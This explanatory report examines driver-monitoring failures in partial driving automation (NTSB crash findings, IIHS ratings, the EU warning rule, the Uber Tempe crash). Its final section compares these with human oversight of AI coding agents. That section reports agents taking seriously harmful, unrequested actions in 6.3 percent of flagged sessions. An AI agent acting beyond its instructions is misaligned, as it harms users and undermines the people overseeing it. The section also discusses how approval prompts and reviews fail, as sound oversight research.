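The alert she received shows that she had looked away for at least 5 seconds with BlueCruise on, and she told police that the car was in "auto drive" mode. Both facts are consistent with overreliance, but an impaired driver may also take risks in an ordinary car. The data include three readings of her eyes off the road at about 77 mph before BlueCruise was on, but these are weak evidence because Ford designed this recording for periods when BlueCruise is running. BlueCruise may have made it easier for her to use a phone. Without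 it, she might have crashed earlier or driven more carefully.

### What the NTSB wants changed

In letters dated April 14, 2026, the NTSB (2026) asks Ford to improve driver monitoring in its new vehicles, and asks NHTSA to require similar improvements in all new Level 2 cars. The monitoring should:

- warn drivers about short glances away that add up over a longer period;
- distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone or other object in front of it;
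- time the first and later alerts so that drivers spend as little time as possible looking away.

The first change addresses the San Antonio crash, and the second addresses the Philadelphia crash. The third, a shorter timer, would help with both drivers' earlier long looks, when the car waited at least 5 seconds. But it would have made no difference in the last seconds at San Antonio unless the timer was shorter than 1.6 seconds or short looks at the road no longer reset it.

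Detecting the phone may be the hardest of the three. A second camera covering the area above the wheel could help, or software could detect the hands and the lower edge of a phone in the existing camera's image. The Philadelphia image contained some of this information, but the gaze classification did not reflect it.

The recommendations to Ford cover new vehicles, so they would not necessarily change the cars already on the road. The NTSB also wants tighter limits on how far drivers can exceed the speed limit, and wants BlueCruise to work only when automatic emergency braking is on. Drivers can currently switch that braking off and still use BlueCruise, although neither of these drivers had.

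The agency asked in its letters for replies within 90 days, by mid-July 2026. It can recommend changes but cannot order them. Its earlier request for monitoring standards, made after the Mountain View crash, led to research but no US rule. NHTSA told investigators in 2025 that SAE International had shown little interest in helping, but that NHTSA could develop standards by itself. NHTSA presented some early results that November.

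The investigators also credit Ford with using both a camera and steering-wheel torque to monitor drivers, and with restricting hands-free driving to mapped highways. A torque sensor alone would probably have done worse in Philadelphia, where the driver's forearms rested on the wheel. The crashes show weaknesses in how Ford used the camera, but they don't justify going back to torque alone.

### Why a billion miles would not settle the question

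Two fatal crashes are few if drivers cover a very long distance hands-free, but such a small count leaves the true rate uncertain. If the total were a billion miles, for example, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between one fatal crash in 4 billion miles and seven in 1 billion.

The crash count may also be too low, since Ford learned of the Philadelphia crash only when investigators called a month later. Hands-free miles are driven only on highways, so a fair comparison, as with Tesla's figures, would need similar drivers in similar cars on the same roads.

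Even a low crash rate would not show that the monitoring works. On most trips, no car is stopped in the lane, so a driver who looks up for 0.2 seconds every 5 seconds arrives safely. Those miles lower the crash rate even though the driver hardly supervised the car.

Ford may already have better data on this. The transmissions that recorded the alerts before these crashes come from a limited number of randomly selected cars. Ford could use them to calculate how many alerts drivers get per hour of hands-free driving, and whether the rate rises as owners gain experience. Glances away from the road that end before the 5-second limit also matter, but to count them Ford would need to record every change of gaze.

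## Cameras and attention reminders: tests, ratings and the European warning rule

A driver monitoring system has to detect when drivers look away and get them to look back. In *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, Mueller and colleagues point out that monitoring is only as effective as the safeguards it triggers. Autopilot's wheel sensor and BlueCruise's easily reset timer both missed distracted drivers. Other carmakers have designed their systems differently. Since July 2026, the European Union has required some form of distraction warning in every new car.

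### Prompts that bring the eyes back

*Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* cites a study without reminders in which drivers looked away from the road for up to 40 seconds at a time, although they were responsible for watching it. At 70 mph, a car travels more than three quarters of a mile in 40 seconds. If a reminder begins after 5 seconds and the driver looks up within another 3, the car travels about 800 feet during the glance. Even a simple reminder can therefore cut off the longest glances if the driver responds by looking at the road.

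Blanco, Atwood and colleagues tested prototype cars on test tracks for NHTSA (*Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts*, 2015). One of their three experiments examined how to prompt distracted Level 2 drivers to watch the road, and whether the prompts kept working over time. This is probably the source of the NTSB's evidence that faster prompts keep drivers more attentive. The most effective methods of handing control back to the driver included a non-visual signal, as one would expect, since a driver reading a phone cannot see an icon on the instrument panel.

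How well a prompt works depends on the distraction. *Driving engagement in partially automated driving* reports that when distractions were mild, prompts about the driving led people to spend less time on other tasks, react faster and crash less often. These seem to be Bai and Feng's experiments, in which prompts had little effect on drivers absorbed in a rewarding task, who most need a reminder. But these prompts were light and easy to ignore. A continuous alarm or a sharp pulse of the brakes might still have worked.

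*Driver Assistant* (2025) describes an attempt to make prompts more persuasive by having a language model write them. Participants sat in a mock cockpit with an eye tracker and watched stretches of road at four levels of risk. The comparison system played fixed messages, such as "Construction zone approaching", based on road conditions, whether or not the driver was distracted. This baseline is weak because any advantage for the language model could come from its wording or from prompting drivers when they needed it. Playing the fixed messages at the same moments as the language model's prompts would separate these two effects.

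Most reminders prompt the driver to look up but don't indicate where. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* argues that a warning may need to guide the driver's attention to a particular place, and studies directional sounds in hands-on Level 2 driving. Such a sound could help a driver who looks up from a phone while a truck is merging from the right. It cannot direct the driver to a hazard that the car has not detected.

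Carmakers can also try to keep drivers involved so that they need fewer reminders. Some systems allow cooperative steering, where the driver can make small corrections within the lane without switching off lane centering. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey in which owners of cars with cooperative steering were 40 to 48 percent less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. Most owners in both groups believed their car allowed cooperative steering, so their beliefs alone don't explain the difference. Differences between buyers could still explain it, because among the systems IIHS has rated, only those from Tesla and General Motors switch off lane centering when the driver steers, and their owners may be more relaxed about automation to begin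 with.

### The IIHS safeguard ratings

IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) reports tests of 14 systems from nine brands. The engineers covered the camera lens, hid the driver's face, or had the driver look down or let go of the wheel. For hands-free systems, the driver also held a foam block about the size of a phone. A system should not switch on under any of these conditions, and should give an alert if it is already running.

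IIHS also timed what happened when the driver stayed disengaged:

| Time since the driver disengaged | What the system should have done by then | Distance covered at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | Begun two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a visual warning | About 1,000 ft |
| 20 s | Added a third kind of alert or begun to slow the car | About 2,050 ft |
| 35 s | Begun to slow the car, whatever alerts it has given | About 3,600 ft |

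If the driver never responds, the system should also call for help and stay unavailable for the rest of the drive. Lexus Teammate was among the quickest to respond. When the test driver looked away while holding a foam block in both hands, it gave a sound and a visual warning after 4 seconds and began an emergency slowdown after 16. Seven of the 14 systems did not give two kinds of alert within 15 seconds.

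The next table gives the overall ratings and the ratings for four of the seven categories in IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards*. "Safety features" covers whether a driver can use the automation without a seat belt, automatic emergency braking or lane departure prevention.

| System | Overall | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Emergency procedures | Safety features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
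| Lexus Teammate | Acceptable | Marginal | Good | Acceptable | Good |
| GM Super Cruise | Marginal | Poor | Good | Good | Good |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link | Marginal | Marginal | Acceptable | Marginal | Acceptable |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist 2.0 | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Marginal | Good |
| Ford BlueCruise | Poor | Acceptable | Good | Marginal | Poor |
| Ford's hands-on system | Poor | Acceptable | Good | Marginal | Poor |
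| BMW Active Driving Assistant Pro | Poor | Marginal | Poor | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Mercedes-Benz Active Distance Assist with steering | Poor | Marginal | Poor | Acceptable | Poor |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Beta) | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Acceptable | Poor |
| Tesla Autopilot | Poor | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Poor |
| Volvo Pilot Assist | Poor | Poor | Poor | Marginal | Poor |
| Lexus Dynamic Radar Cruise Control with lane tracing | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Marginal |
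| Genesis Highway Driving Assist 2 | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Genesis Smart Cruise Control with lane following | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |

IIHS wants a system to check both the driver's gaze and hands, so a car that does one of these well can still lose most of the credit. Super Cruise rated poor for monitoring even though it watches the driver's eyes, while the Mercedes-Benz system, which has no driver-monitoring camera, rated higher, at marginal.

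The overall rating gives some categories more weight than others. Nissan's two systems have the same scores except that the hands-free one did worse on monitoring and better on safety features. The hands-free system rated poor overall and the other marginal, so monitoring must count for more than safety features. For a buyer who cares mainly about distraction, the monitoring and reminder columns are more useful than the overall rating. Ford's systems score best in those columns, although BlueCruise rated poor overall.

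In IIHS's tests, Ford's BlueCruise gave an immediate alert when someone covered the camera or the driver's face, but it did not detect that the driver's hands were busy with something else. IIHS published this result nine days after the crash in Philadelphia, where the driver was probably holding a phone. The disengagement tests that IIHS describes use a driver who stays disengaged, so they would not expose the weakness of BlueCruise's timer, which resets every time the driver looks briefly at the road.

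The ratings describe how a car responds to a staged lapse by a trained employee. IIHS has not shown that owners of better-rated cars look away less. A 10-second limit is also too long for most emergencies, a problem Autopilot's reminders shared.

IIHS expected rapid improvement, and some carmakers were already changing their software in 2024. The Tesla versions in the table predate the December 2023 recall. The ratings page still lists only these 14 systems, and IIHS announced no new round in its news releases from May to October 2026. The institute may be planning to use its awards instead. According to FenderBender's *Insurance Institute for Highway Safety adds vehicle technology to Top Safety Pick*, it intends to add driver attention systems to the criteria for its highest award, Top Safety Pick+, in the coming years. Speed assistance will come first, with ratings in 2027.

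### What triggers a warning in Europe

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) sets out the technical rules for advanced driver distraction warning systems. New types of car, van, truck and bus have needed such a system since July 7, 2024, and all new vehicles since July 7, 2026. The rule does not require a camera, but Larkin (2026) explains in *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning Systems Now Mandatory Across All New EU Vehicles* that systems based only on steering or lane keeping are generally not enough to detect visual distraction, so carmakers typically need sensors that follow the driver's head and eyes.

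The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) divide what the driver can look at into three areas, measured as angles from a standard eye position:

- **Area 1** is the roof and anything more than 55 degrees to the left or right of straight ahead.
- **Area 2** is the windshield and windows, with a margin of 10 degrees around them.
- **Area 3** is everything more than 30 degrees below the horizontal, except what already belongs to Area 1 or Area 2.

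Only a look at Area 3 has to trigger a warning:

| Speed | Longest look at Area 3 before a warning | With allowance for difficult conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h (31 mph) or more | 3.5 s | 5.0 s |
| 20 km/h (12 mph) or more | 6.0 s | 7.5 s |

The allowance applies when the driver, the vehicle or the surroundings make monitoring harder, within limits the carmaker has declared. The warning must include a visual signal and either a sound or something the driver can feel. It may intensify until the driver looks up.

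The areas cover a phone in the lap well but leave large gaps elsewhere. If a center screen is 80 centimeters ahead of the driver's eyes, only the part more than 46 centimeters below eye level can fall in Area 3. The rule does not require a warning when a driver watches a film on a high-mounted screen, turns to talk to a child in the back, or stares out of the side window. The rule also uses angles rather than distances, so a phone held in line with the windshield counts as part of Area 2. Investigators found the same blind spot in BlueCruise. Carmakers may extend Area 3 to close some of these gaps, but they do not have to.

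The rule also covers only single long looks. Neither driver choosing a song in the earlier example would get a warning, because the longest look by either lasts 3.4 seconds. The timer must ignore brief interruptions, such as an error in the image processing, but each carmaker sets the cutoff, which can be as low as 50 milliseconds. A timer that resets after a 0.2-second look at the road would therefore comply.

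The Commission limited the requirements to long visual distraction so that carmakers could meet them with a fairly new technology. By July 2027, it plans to adopt further requirements that cover intermittent distraction, meaning repeated short looks away from the road, and possibly cognitive distraction.

### How strict is the European test?

To approve a vehicle, an inspector has at least one test driver stare at 14 kinds of place, including each knee, the lap, the gear shifter and the infotainment screen. The driver looks at each one at a lower and a higher speed. At the higher speed, the warning must come within 4 seconds, which includes half a second for measurement error. By default, the test driver wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no beard, though carmakers may choose a harder test.

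If the system misses a look, the inspector repeats the test for that place up to two times, using a different distracting action each time. The system fails only if it misses all three looks. Suppose it misses one long look in five, at random. The chance of three misses in a row is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. With 14 places and two speeds there are 28 chances to fail, so the chance of passing is

(1 − 0.008)²⁸ ≈ 0.80

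A system that misses a fifth of long looks at random would pass about 80 percent of the time. Real misses follow patterns, however, and a camera that can never detect a driver looking at one knee would fail. The inspector's test is therefore better at catching blind spots than at catching unreliable systems. The carmaker must also submit evidence from repeated tests with a representative range of drivers.

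### When the car steers itself

The European warning is allowed to switch off automatically while a Level 2 system is running if that system "contains an appropriate driver monitoring system". The annexes do not define "appropriate". The rule therefore mainly benefits people driving manually, while drivers supervising automation depend on whatever monitoring their Level 2 system includes.

UN Regulation 171, which permits hands-free highway driving, deals with Level 2 directly, under the name "driver control assistance systems". A second UN regulation extends the European approach to manual driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025), the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations has adopted Regulation 183, which is based on the Commission's rule and likewise covers prolonged distraction. The Forum voted to adopt it at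 its March 2026 session.

Euro NCAP adds up the time a driver spends looking away from the road, which is stricter than the Commission's rule. However, Euro NCAP awards safety ratings and cannot keep a car off the market. European carmakers therefore have a commercial reason to detect repeated short glances, but they will have a legal one only if the Commission carries out its plan for 2027.

The United States has no standard for distraction monitoring, in manual or Level 2 driving, despite the NTSB's repeated requests. The closest equivalent is a law that, according to Motor1, requires new cars to detect impaired drivers by 2027. Motor1 also reports that NHTSA told Congress in February that no known technology in a car could passively measure a driver's alcohol level. Such a system might have stopped the driver in Philadelphia, but it would not have been aimed at the driver in San Antonio,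 who was sober.

### False alarms and cameras in the cabin

Even a very accurate system can give mostly false warnings, because long looks away are rare. An hour of driving contains about 1,000 stretches of 3.5 seconds. If the camera mistakes one attentive stretch in 1,000 for a long look down, the driver gets about one false warning an hour. A driver who looks down for that long once every two hours would get two false warnings for each correct one, and might reasonably conclude that the system is useless.

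Most owners seem to tolerate the warnings. In a column for Blaze Media (2026), the car journalist Lauren Fix cites an IIHS survey of nearly 3,500 Subaru owners about DriverFocus, a camera system that warns of distraction and drowsiness. Eighty-seven percent used it on most or all drives, and about 70 percent wanted it on their next car. Some reported false alarms or said the warnings came too often, and annoyance was one of the main reasons owners switched it off.

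If the other 13 percent make long glances three times as often as everyone else, they account for 31 percent of all long glances. European drivers can turn the warning off too, but it comes back on whenever they restart the car. This will probably keep more of them using it, but irritate those who have good reason to dislike it, such as drivers whose glasses interfere with the camera.

Most users of partial automation also view attention reminders favorably. Fleet Management Weekly's *Many people treat partially automated vehicles as self driving* reports that, in IIHS's survey of regular users, the vast majority of those who had received reminders found them helpful and felt safer with them. A slim majority of the Autopilot and Super Cruise owners who had experienced a lockout found it irritating. Feeling safer is an ambiguous result, however, because a driver who trusts the car to interrupt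 a dangerous glance away from the road has less reason to end it himself.

Fix objects to the cameras mainly on privacy grounds. She accepts that they may save lives, but fears that carmakers will store or share what they record, as some have done with other driving data, and that insurers or the police will obtain it. Some recording already happens in the United States, since investigators of the Philadelphia crash had a picture of the driver. That picture is the best evidence of how BlueCruise's monitoring failed, and a ban on all recording would deprive investigators of such evidence.

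Under the stricter European rule, the warning system may use a camera but may not identify the person it films. It may continuously record and keep only the data it needs to work, and must do so within a closed system. These limits answer much of Fix's objection as it applies to the warning system, but they do not cover other functions that might use the same camera, and the rule does not protect American drivers.

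### From fewer long glances to fewer crashes

Reminders get drivers to respond, but it is unknown whether they prevent crashes on real roads. Bai and Feng's experiment with mild distractions is the most encouraging evidence, but it involved staged events. Martin Krantz, the chief executive of the monitoring company Smart Eye, says in Larkin's article that the European rule will save lives, but his company sells the technology and he does not estimate how many lives it would save.

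The Commission cites an estimate that distraction causes between 10 and 30 percent of crashes in Europe. A warning can prevent only some of these. If distraction causes 20 percent of crashes, a quarter of those involve a long look down, and the warning prevents half of that quarter, total crashes would fall by 2.5 percent. Researchers would need about 13,000 crashes in each of two similar groups of cars, one with the warning and one without, to detect a difference of twice its standard error.

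Researchers may be able to get those numbers from Europe. Smart Eye estimates that the rule covers 15 million new vehicles a year. For two years, dealers could sell older designs without the warning alongside new designs that had to have it. Researchers could compare the crash rates of the two groups, although the newer designs probably also brake better in an emergency. This comparison would mainly measure the warning's effect on manual driving. To learn whether reminders prevent crashes in Level 2 cars, researchers would also need to know whether the automation was on and which driver-monitoring system was active at the time.

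## From a paid test driver to people who supervise AI agents

Most of the drivers in the earlier studies supervised the automation for their own convenience. An employer can train the people it pays to supervise automation, forbid them to use phones and film them at work. Uber did all three with the operators of its self-driving test cars. On March 18, 2018, one of those cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was streaming a television show on her phone. People who supervise AI agents also often do so as part of a paid job, and some researchers now apply findings about automation to them.

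### The Tempe crash

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own automated driving system. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system could change lanes, turn and stop at traffic lights along a mapped route, and Uber intended it to reach Level 4. Because it was a prototype, the operator had to watch the road throughout and keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake.

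Her task was therefore much like a Level 2 driver's, but with less backup. Uber had switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking and had designed its own system not to brake hard when doing so could make a crash less severe but not prevent it.

At 9:58 p.m., a woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, and then left the operator to handle the emergency. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and begin to respond.

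A camera in the car recorded where the operator looked. "Down" in the table means toward the bottom of the center console, where she had put her phone.

| Period | Where the operator looked |
|---|---|
| 31.5 minutes of driving on public roads | Down 34% of the time; longest glance 26.5 s |
| Nearly 3 minutes before the crash | Down 23 times, 7 of them for at least 3 s; longest glance 6.9 s |
| From 6 s to about 1 s before impact | Down |
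| Last second | At the road; she began to steer 0.02 s before impact |

In total, she looked down for almost 11 minutes. Her longest glance was on the same stretch of road, on her first lap of the route, and lasted long enough for a car at 45 mph to travel a third of a mile. During her last glance, an alert after 5 seconds, like the one in Ford's BlueCruise, would have sounded about when she looked up by herself, too late to help. But it would also have sounded during her earlier long glances, and might have led her to put the phone away.

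### An employer that rarely checked

The operator had completed three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times with the automation on. Uber prohibited phone use and could dismiss operators who broke this rule.

When she began her training, each test car carried two people. One watched the road, and the other sat in the passenger seat and noted unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to one person. It said a new tablet had made note-taking simpler, and the change allowed it to run more cars. General Motors' Cruise used two operators, according to Fortune (2019).

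A second person might have seen the pedestrian and would almost certainly have seen the phone. The operator told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records show that she had not.

Supervisors could have found the problem by watching the video from inside the car, but they rarely watched it unless someone had reported a violation. From April 2017 to February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings. Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

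The 18 violations show that other operators also used phones, but they can't be used to estimate a rate, because Uber mostly checked people who were already under suspicion. The crash is good evidence that pay and a formal duty do not guarantee attention, but weaker evidence that paid supervision must fail, because this operator had little reason to expect anyone to check on her. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites an experiment by Mosier and colleagues (1996) in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system more carefully. After the crash, Uber went back to two operators and installed a camera that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

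### Approving an agent's actions

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps for a user. A coding agent, for example, reads files, changes code and runs commands. It may ask the user for permission before some of these steps, and someone may review the finished code before it goes into a product.

The most detailed figures on permission come from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic reports that people who use Claude Code average 20 hours a week with it. At that rate, they gain 50 hours of experience in two and a half weeks. The Virginia owners took about a year to drive that many hours with both systems on.

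Experienced users give Claude Code more freedom. According to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's data, new users let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and the share rises above 40 percent after roughly 750 sessions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) describes this as a gradual build-up of trust, but notes that the default setting required approval for every action, so some users may have changed the settings to suit themselves. People who distrust the agent may also stop using it before they reach 750 sessions, which would raise the share even if nobody's trust changed.

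Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its steps compared with 5 percent for new users. They may be watching it more closely, or they may be paying the same attention but stepping in differently. A user who approves each action can stop a mistake by refusing permission, while one who lets the agent run has to interrupt it.

Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gives an earlier figure of 93 percent. Neither figure shows that users are careless, because an attentive user would also approve 97 of 100 requests if 97 were harmless.

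Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers to work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

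The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users and may have been less careful. The decline is also less certain than the low average. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline is based on comparing different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Users start a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks turned off, which avoids the requests altogether. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

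Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89 percent of the same dangerous commands. The check did much better than the testers, but the company was promoting its own product, and the comparison leaves out how often the check blocks harmless commands. Like automatic emergency braking, the check does not depend on the user's attention, but the user still has to deal with whatever it misses.

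### Checking the finished work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice faults in a coding agent's work. Thirty-six participants completed programming tasks with the agent while the researchers recorded their gaze, heart signals and on-screen actions. The agent produced correct code, code with a fault that caused a visible failure, or code with a silent defect that passed the available checks.

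Participants easily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, while remaining highly confident. Some made only general checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it. Similarly, some drivers on the Swedish test track looked at an obstacle without concluding that they had to act.

In companies, the volume of code adds to the difficulty. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked them to double their output with AI. The study measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues usually review before accepting. The table gives the share of pull requests that received each kind of review.

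| | Early in the study | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The lower share of pull requests with comments does not necessarily mean that reviewers paid less attention, because the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times. If 39 percent of the earlier pull requests received comments and 21 percent of the later ones did, the number with comments rose by about two thirds, slightly more than the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approving about twice as many without comment as before.

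Reviewers may therefore have had more code to review in the same amount of time, rather than having become complacent. Partial automation does not create this problem for drivers, because it does not give them more road to watch.

Reviewers also did not seem to trust AI-written code more than other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those labeled as AI-written were about as likely as others to receive a human review and drew about 9 percent more comments. In leading open-source AI projects, however, Bodkin and colleagues found fewer human comments per line as output grew, and far fewer for automated accounts. Both results can be right because AI-written pull requests at the company were about 56 percent longer, which would spread the same number of comments over more lines.

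The share of accepted changes that the company reversed did not rise, which suggests that quality did not drop sharply. But developers reverse a change only after someone notices that it is bad. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not capture service failures or code that is hard to maintain, so, as with crash records, harm could exist without appearing in the data.

### Authors who use the comparison

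*Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) directly borrows SAE International's levels of driving automation. It argues that companies should match the level of oversight to the code, as carmakers match automation to driving conditions, because reviewing all AI-written code is too slow and reviewing none of it violates regulations in some industries. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* likewise treats an agent's autonomy as a choice its developers make, separate from the agent's capabilities.

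These proposals can clarify who is supposed to supervise what, but assigning someone a role does not ensure that they perform it. A company that requires a person to approve certain code has given that person the same kind of duty Uber gave its operator, and it still has to find out whether they read the code.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) draw on older research into automation, including aviation, to argue that people who rarely need to intervene lose awareness of what the system is doing, and eventually the skill to correct it. They add that an agent's user must supervise it while pursuing their own goal, and that the agent produces more material than anyone can read. Their account is plausible, but it relies on earlier studies and does not measure how much supervision deteriorates.

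*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about the comparison, although it does not set out to reject it. In this exploratory study, developers supervised coding agents by configuring them, planning the task and verifying the work as it progressed. A developer can prevent some mistakes by giving better instructions, whereas a driver can choose when to switch on lane centering but can hardly tell it how to handle the next junction. Studies of drivers who watch and take over therefore reveal little about preventing mistakes through instructions.

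### Time, mistakes and practice

The clearest difference is how long the person has to respond. The Tempe operator had a few seconds, but a permission request stays on the screen until the user answers it, and a pull request can wait until the next day. Measurements of takeover time do not transfer to these decisions. They may be more relevant when the agent runs without asking for permission, because it can delete files before anyone has read what it is doing. Even when the agent waits, the user may feel rushed. One interviewee in Dissanayake and colleagues' study admitted to paying less attention when short of time.

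Unlike a fatal crash, many of an agent's mistakes are also reversible. A developer can usually restore an earlier version of the code. But an agent can publish confidential data or delete records from a database that customers depend on. Anthropic used a model to grade the harm in sessions that its safety system had flagged. In 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent took a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. The share among all sessions is probably much lower, but approval did not prevent every serious mistake.

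Some mistakes matter much more than others, so it makes sense for users to check selectively, and there is some evidence that they do. They reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3 percent of its permission requests. This may be self-regulation, like a driver putting the phone down in heavy traffic. Alternatively, users may have more preferences about plans and reject one to ask for something different.

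Agent users get more practice at intervening than drivers do. At a rejection rate of 3 percent, someone who receives 100 requests a day refuses about three, while a Level 2 driver may go weeks without an emergency. People are poor at watching a system that rarely fails, so frequent corrections could help agent users stay alert, though most of these corrections probably concern ordinary errors. Dangerous commands may be as rare as stopped cars on an empty highway, and the testers saw only one such command.

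### When looking away is part of the job

A Level 2 driver who watches videos is neglecting a duty, but a person who gives an agent an hour's work may reasonably do something else in the meantime. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed scrolled through YouTube while the agent worked. This does no harm if the user then checks the result properly. According to Anthropic, the car company Nuro runs agents overnight and its engineers review the results in the morning. The share of time people spend on other tasks is therefore a poor measure of how well they supervise an agent.

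In this respect, the user is closer to a Level 3 driver, but a Level 3 system is supposed to recognize when it needs help. An agent that has misunderstood its task may present the result as finished, without warning the user that anything is wrong.

Some companies no longer require people to check the code that AI agents write. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Others want people to remain accountable at every step. Drivers of Level 2 cars are still required to watch the road.

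It is also harder to tell whether an agent's user is paying attention than whether a driver is looking at the road. A user may have the right code on the screen without thinking about it, or sit still because they are reading carefully. Dissanayake and colleagues therefore warn against treating activity as proof that a user is evaluating the work. Clicking "approve", like nudging a steering wheel, is weak evidence of attention.

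Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors ask the people responsible for a piece of AI research to explain it without help from an AI, much as a student defends a thesis. If nobody could explain the important parts, work on it would stop. This would reveal more about people's understanding than counting approvals, but Bodkin and colleagues have not shown that it prevents mistakes.

Employers could also plant known faults and count how many of them people find. Nobody can safely leave a stopped car on a highway to see whether ordinary drivers notice it, but changing the text of a permission request, as in Anthropic's experiment, is safe as long as the dangerous command never runs. Researchers can therefore measure the mistakes that result from inattention more easily in people who supervise agents than in drivers, even though attention is harder to observe.

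### Which driving results to test on agent users

The best-supported hypothesis is that people miss more faults when nothing signals a failure. Dissanayake and colleagues tested the same participants with silent and visible faults, so differences between people cannot easily explain the result. Silent failures in cars are a similar problem, but the cause may differ, because a driver may not respond in time, while a programmer may have plenty of time and choose the wrong check.

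Another hypothesis is that people who get routine prompts learn to respond routinely, as the Tesla newcomers learned to nudge the wheel. The decline in the testers' refusals fits this hypothesis but does not establish it. A stronger experiment would randomly vary how many harmless requests people see before a dangerous one and count those who quit early.

It is less certain that people who supervise AI agents become less attentive with experience, as the Virginia owners' glances suggested drivers might. Experienced Claude Code users approve more sessions in advance, but they also interrupt more often. They may have learned which tasks the agent handles well. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same users for months and compare how many planted faults they detect at the start and at the end.

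There is no good reason yet to apply limits on glance length to people who supervise agents, or to assume that reminders to look at the screen would help them. It is also unclear whether doing something else while the agent works makes people worse at checking the result. They could return with a poor grasp of what the agent has done, or the break could help them read the result with fresh eyes. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to watch the agent or do different work, then giving both groups the same faulty code to review.
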